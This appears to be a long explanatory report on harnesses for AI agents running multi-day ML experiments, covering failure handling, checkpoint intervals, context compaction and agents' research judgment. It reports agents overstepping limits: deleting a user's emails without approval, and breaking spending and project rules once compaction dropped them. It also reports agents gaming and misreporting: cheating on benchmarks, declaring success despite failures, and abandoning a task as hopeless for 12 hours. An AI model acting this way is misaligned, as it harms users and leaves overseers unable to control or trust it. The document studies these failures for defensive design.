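An agent can wait for a job by checking on it every, say, five minutes. A four-hour run then takes 48 calls to the language model, and the company's twenty runs take 960. Nearly all of these checks find nothing new, and each adds text to the context window. The agent can also simply keep the launch command open until the job ends, but then a timeout on the command can kill the job, as happened to Opus 4.5.

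Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which improves the models that rank advertisements, shuts down while its jobs run. After an engineer approves its plan, the agent launches a job and hands it to a background system to monitor. When the job ends, that system restarts the agent from its saved state. Waiting therefore requires no language-model calls, and the agent can continue this way for weeks.

This works only if the background system can detect when a job has ended. The harness in *MLE Agents*, the search-ranking campaign at the same company, confirms that each job has ended by checking two independent status signals, so that one faulty signal doesn't cause a crashed run to be recorded as a result.

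A hung job never exits, so the harness needs another way to detect the failure. Foreman's launcher monitors the log and kills a job that has printed nothing for a set time. One evening in May 2026, a job at Argonne finished step 37 and then stopped printing, without an error. Thirty minutes later, the launcher killed it, replaced one machine on a guess because no message identified the faulty one, and restarted the job within seconds. The job had reached step 296 when its time allocation ran out about 20 minutes later. A shorter limit would have saved some idle time but might kill healthy jobs during a slow save or evaluation.

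If the Ranking Engineer Agent wakes to a failure, it consults a runbook, a written list of common failures and how to respond to them. It may drop experiments that clearly ran out of memory or whose loss exploded, and it tries to debug infrastructure failures itself. Dropping an experiment is sensible when hundreds of ideas are waiting, but the idea behind an experiment that ran out of memory may still be good. A company with only twenty runs would do better to have its agent repair the job and retry it once. Meta gives no figures for how often the runbook leads to the right response.

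### What failed jobs cost

In Meta's search-ranking campaign, 2,798 attempts (about 69%) failed or needed a retry, and 1,252 runs completed. The failed attempts used only about 600 of the campaign's 5,600 job-hours, or 11%, because they lasted 13 minutes on average, compared with four hours for a completed run. If they had failed halfway through a normal run, they alone would have used about 5,600 job-hours, roughly doubling the compute the campaign needed.

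So the timing of a failure matters more than how often jobs fail. An agent can catch many failures early by running a tiny trial job, like the one in the company's permission plan, whenever the code changes, and then reloading the trial's checkpoint. Wrong paths, missing files and most memory errors show up this way within minutes. Even early failures add up. At 64 GPUs per job and *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, Meta's 600 job-hours would cost about $134,000.

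A trial job can't prevent a network fault an hour later. Meta's harness resubmits a job up to two more times after temporary faults, without involving an engineer. If every attempt had failed independently 69% of the time, about a third of jobs would have failed all three attempts. But infrastructure faults probably come in bursts, so three quick attempts may all fall within the same outage. Waiting longer before each retry helps. Foreman's launcher can wait 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 60 seconds, which is long enough for a brief fault but not for an hour-long outage.

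Resubmission also needs a limit, because some failures recur every time. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that restarted 35 times after machine failures. Large jobs had priority on the cluster, so its restarts interrupted other people's jobs 548 times. Foreman's launcher stops retrying after two attempts that end before the first training step, which suggests that the configuration is at fault. An agent can then read the error and change something before anyone uses more GPU time.

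Large and small jobs fail for different reasons. On the larger of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, 24% of jobs stopped because the program returned an error, while identified hardware failures affected about 0.2%. But those 0.2% accounted for 19% of all GPU time, because big, long jobs are much more likely to include a machine that breaks. An agent running short jobs on eight GPUs mostly has to worry about errors in its own code, but the interval between checkpoints becomes important for long jobs on many machines.

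### How often to save a checkpoint

Kokolis and colleagues estimate 6.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days on that cluster, where each machine has eight GPUs. At that rate, a job on 64 GPUs would fail about every 19 days, and a job on about 1,200 GPUs would fail once a day.

Suppose a job needs 72 hours and failures come at random, once every 24 hours on average. The chance of finishing without a failure is *e*^(−72/24), or about 5%. A job that saved nothing and started over after each failure would take about 19 days on average.

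With checkpoints, a failure destroys only the work since the last save. Let δ be the time a save takes, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between saves. The share of time lost is then roughly

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is time spent saving, and the second is work repeated after a failure, which comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard approximation *T* = √(2δ*M*). If a save takes 5 minutes and *M* is 1,440 minutes, *T* is √14,400, or 120 minutes.

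| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 2 hours | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 hours | 2.1% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| 8 hours | 1.0% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

With a save every two hours, the 72-hour job takes about 8% longer, or around 78 hours. The more detailed formula that Kokolis and colleagues use gives the same answer if restarting takes no time, and a ten-minute restart adds less than one percentage point. An interval twice or half the ideal length adds only two more points, so a rough guess at the failure rate is enough.

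Faster saves allow more frequent checkpoints. At Argonne, a checkpoint of a 20-billion-weight model was 232 gigabytes and stalled training for about 24 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the formula gives a save every 12 minutes and about 7% of training time lost. Foreman reduced the stall to 5.4 seconds by copying the checkpoint to ordinary memory and writing it to disk in the background. The first version crashed a large job because the background writes competed with training for the same network. Limiting how many machines write at once fixed this. The code also writes a small "complete" file last, so a restarted job can skip a half-written checkpoint.

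For the company's eight-GPU jobs, hardware failures alone hardly justify saving before the end. Jobs of that size failed about every 48 days in the data from Kokolis and colleagues. If a save takes one minute, the formula gives about six hours between saves, which is longer than the run. The planned hourly saves take under 2% of the run time and are still worthwhile, because the stop service may interrupt a job much more often than hardware failures do.

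A checkpoint must also contain more than the weights. Foreman's list includes the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generator state and the position in the training data. If the code doesn't save its position in the data, the resumed job may train twice on some examples, which makes it hard to compare with an uninterrupted run. An agent that writes its own training script can easily leave something out. It can check for this by stopping a tiny job halfway, resuming it and comparing the loss with that of an uninterrupted job.

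### Agents that diagnose training faults

When a fault leaves a job running slowly or recurs after every restart, someone has to find the cause. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes how coding agents did this at the chipmaker AMD. The agents followed written runbooks and could read the logs, the source code and a database of measurements from every machine, but they could not submit or cancel jobs. Of the five published cases, four involve problems on jobs with 192 GPUs and one is a routine speed analysis.

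In the first of these, training speed had fallen by 23% without an error. The agent found that four of the 24 machines had network trouble and that each change in speed matched an event on one of them. A person resubmitted the job without those four machines, and speed rose by 30%, back to its original level.

Another job crashed with a message that two of its tasks had stopped responding and were dead. The agent noticed that one of these tasks had logged a normal training step and then its own shutdown. Both machines had also drawn full power for the whole 15 minutes in which they were supposedly silent. The fault was in the software that checks whether tasks are alive, and it had been killing every job that saved checkpoints. Resubmitting the job would not have fixed it, so a harness that resubmits automatically should count how often each error message recurs.

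The third, much smaller fault made a job that resumed from a checkpoint run 1% slower than an identical job that started fresh. The agent compared measurements and found about 17 extra active threads on each machine, left over from loading the checkpoint. Two patches cut the gap to 0.15%. Even a 1% slowdown could distort the results of a campaign to make training faster, because a resumed candidate would look worse than it is.

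The last job slowed down even though all its hardware was healthy. Its model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The agent found that a measure of how evenly the model spread its tokens spiked just as the slowdown began, and concluded that the model's new routing needed more communication between machines. This diagnosis is plausible but rests on timing. The evidence is better for the faulty machines and the leftover threads, because removing them restored most or all of the speed.

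All five are successes that AMD chose to publish about its own tools, so they show what such agents can do but not how often they are right. Huang and Gu acknowledge that several cases were hard to diagnose at first and took repeated analysis and correction. They also warn that diagnosis can fail when measurements are missing or two faults occur together, and they want a person to confirm any high-impact action. An agent could reasonably decide on its own to leave a suspect machine out of the next job, but an engineer should first approve any patch to software that other teams' jobs depend on.

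## Keeping the project's memory when the agent's context is reset

An agent that runs a project for a week has to keep track of what it has tried, which jobs are running and what the engineer told it on Monday. Its context window will probably fill up several times in that week, so it needs a memory outside its context window, just as a training job needs a saved checkpoint to resume.

### What happens when the context window fills

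Every command an agent runs adds the command itself, its output and the model's reasoning to the agent's context. The agents in *RSI Arena* made about 4,400 tool calls each. If a call adds 1,000 tokens on average, each agent would accumulate 4.4 million tokens, but Claude Fable 5 can read only 1 million at once.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes what popular coding agents do when the context window is nearly full. The harness counts tokens during the session. When the count passes a threshold, for example 95% of the window, the harness sends the conversation to a language model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. The summary replaces the conversation, and the agent continues from there. The full history usually stays on disk but is no longer in the model's context.

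At the next compaction, the model summarises a conversation that begins with the previous summary. Anything missing from the first summary will also be missing from later ones, unless the agent comes across it again. OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

Summarising the full history from scratch each time would avoid this, but it is too expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Doing that before each of 4,400 tool calls would take 78 days.

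Suppose the company's engineer writes on Monday: "Raise the score on the 500 questions. Change one thing per run. Don't train on the 100 study questions." By Wednesday, the summary will almost certainly contain the goal, the best score and the running job, because the agent needs these for its next step. The rule about the study questions matters only when the agent runs short of training data, and by then the summary may no longer include it.

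### How often rules disappear

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost emails this way in February 2026. She had asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing without her approval. This worked on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction to wait for approval, and the agent started deleting emails.

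*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in 100 sessions with an open-weight model. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told them to continue, agents deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. It may not have helped more because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

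In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, a rule such as a $100 spending limit appears early in the session, ordinary work follows, and then the agent receives a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. With the rule still in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it 30% of the time, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. Agents that were never given the rule carried out the request 47% of the time.

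Chen also checked whether each summary still contained the rule, including in tests where planted text encouraged the model to drop it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Editing the summaries by hand gave more direct evidence. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary, but never after it was put back.

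Violations of rules specific to one organisation increased the most after compaction, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Nearly all of a machine-learning project's rules are specific to it, so a model won't have learned in training that, for example, this company's 100 study questions are off limits.

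Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so the 30% is probably high for a harness that allows longer ones. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words. But repeated compaction makes the problem worse, and after four rounds agents broke the rule 78% of the time.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same loss in much longer work. In one of their benchmarks, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

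They also examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. Compaction lost 6% of the statements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Change one thing per run" is an instruction about how to work, and "don't train on the study questions" is about what to leave alone.

Estimates of the total loss vary widely. Summaries in those real sessions kept 81% of all instructions, while Wang and colleagues found that only 17% survived. The 81% includes product descriptions, which are easy to keep. Wang and colleagues added rules to long conversations about other things and summarised those conversations mostly with small open-weight models. The real sessions are the better guide for a team using a leading model, but even their summaries lost more than a third of the working rules, which is far too many.

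Losing the rules during compaction barely shows in benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the choice of threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their code and results from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Losing the rules doesn't explain why agents cheated in these tests, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

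Storing the rules outside the summary works much better than asking for a better summary. When Chen's harness copied the rules back into the context word for word after each compaction, violations fell to zero. This took about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the rules and append them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. A summary prompt written to save the rules preserved less than 40% in the hardest setting.

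Chen also found that always keeping the oldest message prevented violations, but this would not protect rules the engineer adds later in the project.

### What no summary can keep

A more capable model may write better summaries, but Tirmazi and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how good they can be. They treat compaction as a game in which a condenser reads the history and writes a message of limited length, and an interpreter then has to answer a question from that message alone. This is difficult because the condenser must finish the message before the question arrives.

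Computer scientists study this arrangement as one-way communication, in which one person sends another a single message. The theorem states that, for a given set of questions and a permitted error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. Known minimum lengths for messages therefore apply to summaries too, however capable the model that writes or reads them.

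One example is the question "have we already tried this?" Suppose a summary must recognise all *N* rejected ideas and may wrongly flag a new idea with probability ε. In the worst case, it needs at least

*N* × log₂(1/ε) bits

Meta's harness rejected 772 candidates in its search-ranking campaign. With an error rate ε of 1%, a summary of those rejections needs at least about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes, about as much space as 100 words of English. A summary that must never be wrong about any possible idea has to identify the entire list, so its minimum size approaches the length of the list. Recording why each idea failed takes more space.

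In practice, summaries can fall far short of what the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it before compaction that it would later be asked only whether an address was on the list. After compaction, it answered between 51% and 56% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summary. With the whole list in context, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

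The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, which doesn't help in recognising a particular one. The test covered only one service on an unusual task, and a project log has more structure than a list of web addresses. Still, an agent in a long campaign often needs to look up one exact item among hundreds. A searchable file gives an exact answer and doesn't have to fit in the context.

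### Why keeping everything fails too

A team could instead put the whole history in the prompt for as long as it fits. One problem is context rot, the tendency of models to reason less well as their input grows, even when the context window isn't full.

The first version of Meta's search-ranking agent received its full, unstructured experiment history, and 33.8% of its edits were malformed, compared with 0.8% in the redesigned version. If malformed edits were independent, all seven edits in a typical iteration would be usable 6% of the time at the old rate and 95% of the time at the new one.

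Instead of the full history, the agent in *MLE Agents* now sees the model's current settings, recent results, advice from the engineers, and a list headed "What Didn't Work". Each entry on that list gives the measured effect of a failed change, such as an optimizer setting that made the objective 6.2% worse. The harness leaves out old successes and those already built into the model. A separate file keeps the complete record, with the hypothesis, code version, job number, scores and decision for every candidate.

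The redesign also changed the objective, the number of candidates per iteration and the format rules for edits, so these figures don't show how much the shorter history helped. Strict format rules alone could explain much of the improvement, since a malformed edit is a formatting error.

A more controlled test at YouTube suggests that the order of an agent's experiment journal matters more than its length. Wang and colleagues gave their model-tuning agent different versions of its journal. The full history, sorted, worked better than the same history unsorted, a short list of top results, or no history.

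An agent needs a short, current account of the project, with the details in files it can look up. Saving everything to disk isn't enough. When Salle and colleagues tested writing the full conversation to a file before each compaction and putting the file's location in the summary, scores did not improve on any of their three benchmarks. On one that involves replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

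### Salesforce's ten-day campaign

Nijkamp and colleagues built a harness at Salesforce around such files and asked its agent to reproduce a published reinforcement-learning result. To keep GPUs busy, reinforcement-learning code may train a model on attempts at a task that an older version of the model made. The published study found that training collapses when the attempts are too old, and that correcting for the difference between the two versions prevents the collapse.

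For eight of the campaign's ten days, a timer woke the agent about every 55 minutes, 211 times in all. Its context was reset 47 times, or once every four or five wake-ups. The agent ran about 40 experiments and used 2,215 of its 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,700 at *Athanor*'s price. At the daily check-in, a person answered the questions the agent could not settle. The agent reproduced the collapse and the effect of the correction on models of two sizes.

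At each wake-up, the main agent, called the driver, reads the project files, applies any rules set in advance, decides what to do, acts and updates the files. It also schedules the next wake-up. The harness keeps the session open until the driver has written its checkpoint, a short text file about the project (not a saved model).

A new session reads the files in a fixed order, and the driver does the same after every compaction.

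| Order | File | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint | The current state of the project, with a source file for every number |
| 2 | Standing decisions | The person's earlier answers, which still apply |
| 3 | Plan | The work ahead |
| 4 | Open unknowns | Questions the agent has not settled |
| 5 | Active experiment cards | For each experiment, the hypothesis, success criteria, early-stopping rule, compute cap and random seed |

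The driver rewrites the checkpoint to describe the current state, but only appends to a sixth file, the journal. If the journal is newer than the checkpoint, the new session relies on the journal. This matters when a session crashes after recording an event in the journal but before updating the checkpoint.

The experiment cards let the agent make decisions in a new session without access to the earlier conversation. If a card written on Monday sets the conditions for stopping a run, an agent starting a new session on Thursday only has to compare the latest results with the card.

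The driver saves context by reading at most forty lines of any log or source file and leaving the rest to other agents, called workers, which report back in summaries. Most workers used cheaper models. The harness gives each job to the cheapest kind of model likely to manage it, and a more capable model reviews the result. If the work fails review, the worker tries again with feedback. If it fails a second time, the job goes to a stronger model.

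The workers ran 403 routine sessions and 35 with stronger models, and the routine sessions accounted for 86% of the spending on workers. The cheaper models' share of total spending was lower, because the 86% excludes the driver and 25 separate analysis sessions, which used the most capable kind of model.

Nijkamp and colleagues describe three episodes. In the first, the larger model had to train on a single machine. After three worker sessions, each training step still took 958 seconds, and the cause was unknown. The driver then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood, with a prediction for each. One worker ran trials while the driver read the measurements and sent new directions every half hour. Within one session, the step time fell to 180 seconds, without help from a stronger model. The regular directions probably helped, but one successful session after three failures isn't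 enough to rule out luck.

The second episode involved a reviewer, a separate session that sees the plan and the evidence but none of the conversation, so it hasn't spent days defending the plan. Anthropic has found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is mediocre. At Salesforce, 30 reviews produced seven critical findings. One reviewer found that a model could pass the automated checks for a set of tasks without solving the tasks, so the driver had the set rebuilt. Another reviewer caught a planned stopping rule that would have compared one run with a temporary dip in its control run.

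In the third episode, a worker watching a training job ended its session before the job finished, which left a machine idle until the driver next woke up. The driver added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness was then changed to prevent a worker from ending its session while its job is running, and the problem did not recur. Unlike the written rule, this check doesn't depend on the model remembering to follow it.

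This campaign shows that an agent can lose its context 47 times and still finish a ten-day project. Nijkamp and colleagues call it "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". A single campaign can't show how often the method would succeed, and nobody ran the same project with a simpler harness to find out which of the method's many parts were necessary.

The choice of task also helped, because the agent knew what result to expect and so had a way to tell when something was wrong. But it redesigned the test environment for the final comparison four times, and knowing the expected result created a risk that it would stop once that result appeared. The reviewers provide some protection against this, though an independent repeat would provide more.

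### A project file that survives a reset

The company with the product manuals doesn't need seven levels of files for a one-week job. One page like this would cover most of what a new session needs:

```
PROJECT STATE, rewritten Wednesday 14:10

Goal: raise the share of the 500 test questions answered correctly
Rules, in the engineer's words:
  - Change one thing per run.
  - Don't train on the 100 study questions.
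  - Average answer time must stay at or below 2 seconds.

Baseline: 69.0%, 70.2%, 71.8% in three runs (results/runs01-03.csv)
Best so far: run 07, 73.4%, not yet repeated (results/run07.json)
Running: run 09, job 48213, due about 17:05 (cards/run09.txt)
Budget: 225 of 800 GPU-hours used, 40 reserved for run 09

Failed: run 05, doubled learning rate, loss exploded at step 40
        run 06, manuals without questions, 66.2%
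Unknown: do the longer answers from run 07 break the 2-second limit?
Next: score run 09, then repeat run 07 with a new seed
```

The job number lets a new session find the running job instead of starting it again. The baseline scores and the words "not yet repeated" stop the agent from treating 73.4% as settled. The failed runs are listed with their results, so a later session can judge whether an idea is worth retrying under different conditions.

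The harness should put this page into the context at the start of every session and after every compaction, since the agent may not open the file unprompted. The harness should copy the rules from a separate file that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, the agent could change their wording a little each time it rewrites the page.

A file can also preserve a mistake. If run 06 scored badly only because of a fault in the data, the agent will read in every later session that the idea failed. Someone can check the source files, but only if they suspect an error.

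### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to work for days without forgetting comes from the harness, and that studies trace much of what goes wrong with agents to the harness rather than the model. *MLE Agents* likewise attributes its success to the loop around the model. But Meta's engineers used one model throughout and acknowledge that they can't compare the model's influence with the loop's. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues list measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute among the field's open problems.

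Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, provide better evidence because they varied both. They ran four open-weight models in each of four harnesses. These are the average scores on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long contexts:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 21 | 31 | 29 | 51 |
| MiniMax M3 | 24 | 21 | 13 | 87 |
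| Kimi K2.7 | 8 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9 | 21 | 15 | 36 |

The harness mattered more than the model on the long-context test. The gap between a model's best and worst harness averaged 44 points, while the gap between the best and worst model in the same harness averaged about 25. On a set of software-engineering tasks, the harness mattered slightly less than the model, with a gap of 22 points between harnesses and 27 between models. These models are fairly similar in strength, however, and including a much stronger or weaker one would make the choice of model look more important.

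A model can score badly in a harness where another model does much better, so a large gap between harnesses doesn't prove that the worse one is at fault. On a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi scored about 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, but 70 in OpenCode. MiniMax scored 58 and 63 in the first two harnesses. Kimi's low scores came from the combination of model and harness, so there may be no general answer to whether most failures come from the model or the harness.

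Stronger models may need less help from the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context was running out. Anthropic added full context resets, which make the harness slower and more complicated, and had to reconsider them when Opus 4.5 arrived.

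Models differ greatly in how well they summarise. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three anti-cheating rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5. Chen swapped the models that wrote the summaries and found that violations depended mostly on which model had written them. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Better models could therefore prevent much of the damage from compaction without any change to the harness.

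The evidence suggests that better models will probably make many of the harness's workarounds unnecessary, including forced resets, elaborate summary prompts and perhaps the forty-line reading limit. They won't remove the need for a timer or for a record outside the context, because processes will still end and no summary can include everything the agent will later need.

The project page and the protected rules are worth keeping in any case, because they take up only a few hundred tokens and losing a rule can ruin a week's work. Whenever a team changes models, it can test whether each of the other parts is still useful by repeating a small job without it.

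## Deciding what to try next and when to give up

An agent can check its project page for what it has already tried, but it still has to choose the next experiment and recognise when a line of work isn't making progress. The most detailed evidence on how agents make these choices comes from Kirgis and colleagues. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the answers.

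### The shadow evaluations

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and neither was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The Personas question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. TabPFN is a family of models that make predictions from tables of data. For that question, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data.

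The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at a method and helped set budgets they thought were sufficient. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and 120 hours. The agent could delegate work to other agents and check its remaining time and money. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from an agent that saw only the finished paper. People stepped in to fix a crash in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite.

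The Personas paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand about how this would go expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

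The graders were also impressed by the literature reviews, and they found the agents' starting hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Most of the trouble came later, when the agents had to decide which hypotheses to pursue, how to test them and what to do when they failed.

### Five ways the projects went wrong

The agents had a poor sense of the standard good research must meet. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of each trait, so the count could rise without any deeper change in personality. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

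The agents also responded to criticism without fixing the research. One of the TabPFN agent's AI reviewers pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing works, which is close to Nguyen's objection. The agent went through ten rounds of review and got a "weak reject" each time. It mostly added caveats or narrowed its claims, when the research needed a stronger test or a different kind of detector. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, similarly noticed that its agent replaced each hypothesis it dropped with a narrower and duller one.

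Neither agent ever started over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper about the negative result. The assignment may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and offered no way to abstain, but the agent had plenty of time to try something else first. It could have given the question to a helper agent that knew nothing about the failures. Both agents often used such helpers for other work but rarely to restart.

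The agents also misused their time and budgets. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration, covering three methods. A quick test of the first method gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. It spent just over a third of its model budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

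The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent accepts a rule and later stops following it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Compaction probably explains some of this. But lost context is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two projects failed in much the same way even though the harness bug also reset the TabPFN agent's context 14 times and the Personas agent's only 5 times.

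### GPT-5.6 Sol spends too early

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw or Opus had caused the earlier problems. If the agent stopped with budget left, the harness had another model review the draft and then restarted the agent with that review. Like the Opus agents, Sol ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. But it did find and use a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

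Sol had the opposite budget problem from Opus. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. That is about $60 an hour, compared with about $21 if it had spread the money evenly over six days. Most of the money went to trying one hypothesis after another. Sol had used most of its budget by the time it began testing a candidate at a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing.

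The setup may have contributed, since Sol ran several agents at once and the harness restarted it whenever it stopped early. Still, the two cases show that "use your full budget" is an inadequate instruction, because it might have helped Opus, but Sol needed to use its budget more slowly.

### How much two papers can show

The study covers two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have judged a different approach more harshly. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and how they read the logs. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on one idea.

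Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because anyone can check that the papers were too long and that six failed signals don't rule out a seventh. Bias could more easily have influenced which faults the team noticed and how it grouped them. The five failures are best read as a careful description of a few runs, with no estimate of how often each occurs. The team also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities on frontier AI research, and companies have released stronger models since.

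Other researchers have found similar faults. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have agents write a machine-learning paper from start to finish, and three attempts failed. They list weak scientific taste and declaring success despite obvious failures among the causes. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) names a limited range of ideas and short-sighted hill-climbing as general faults of autonomous research agents.

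### The same faults when a program keeps score

An agent can persist with a bad idea even when it has a clear score to judge by. *MLE Agents* reports that in an early version of Meta's search-ranking system, the agent tried eight optimizer changes in a row, and all failed. That version tested one change at a time, and each test took roughly 6 to 10 hours, so the eight tests would have taken two to three days. The agent stopped trying optimizer changes when an engineer redirected it to the model's architecture.

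In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) saw agents repeat an idea under new names. They took five papers featured at 2025 conferences, removed the new method from each paper's code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. In more than 20 runs, agents proposed methods with names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. All of them trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to whatever mattered for earlier categories.

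The main agent, which used GPT-5, beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve.

In a separate test, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea behind the missing method, but the agent still failed to beat the older methods. GPT-5 therefore had serious trouble with execution, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering but failed on judgment. The difference may reflect progress between models, although the tasks also differed. Even with a score to guide them, the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval fell far short of the human method.

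A practitioner's account suggests that overcommitting to one plan can waste time even when the result is good. One agent spent about 14 hours on a multi-stage training plan, while another reached the same performance tier on the same task in under three hours by trying 19 simpler alternatives. At that rate, the first agent could have tried about 90. The chief executive of a company that builds harnesses for research agents gave this account in an article arguing that agents need this kind of supervision. The account doesn't name the task or give the scores, so it illustrates the risk but can't show that simple attempts usually work better.

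### Minimum exploration time

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early in pilot runs, so in the main runs they did not let an agent start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless another agent judged that it had explored enough. The Personas agent still settled on a method after 5 hours, and the TabPFN agent committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than planned.

The exception weakened the gate because it let one model excuse another from the rule. Even a strict 48-hour wait might not have helped much, because an agent can spend the time running more tests of the idea it already chose. A better gate would require a result from each of the three planned methods. The harness can check that those results exist, but a person still has to judge whether the methods differ and the tests were fair.

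The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness using the pilot logs. It gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the harness without fixing the main problems. Raising the model's reasoning effort helped more. The pilots, which ran without extended reasoning, produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing than the main runs, but both had the same five failures.

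### Lists of failed ideas

After the eight optimizer changes failed, Meta's engineers added that kind of change to the agent's "What Didn't Work" list. This helps, but *MLE Agents* reports that the agent can still get stuck on a kind of change that keeps failing.

One possible reason is that the agent can rename the idea or vary it slightly. If a list records only that SACL failed, an agent may regard ELoRA as new. The entry should instead describe the method the versions share and include how many have failed. The agent can then explain what would be different this time before it proposes another version.

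A list can also make an agent give up too easily. *Beyond Final Scores*, an evaluation of agents on long research tasks, found that reusing past experience sometimes helps agents make later decisions and sometimes misleads them. The same chief executive describes an agent that retrieved ten accurate notes about memory limits, data-loading errors and long training times, concluded that the task was hopeless and did nothing for 12 hours. The fix, turning off one data-loading option, took about ten minutes to rediscover. An entry should therefore include the cause of the failure, if known, and any change that might make the idea worth retrying.

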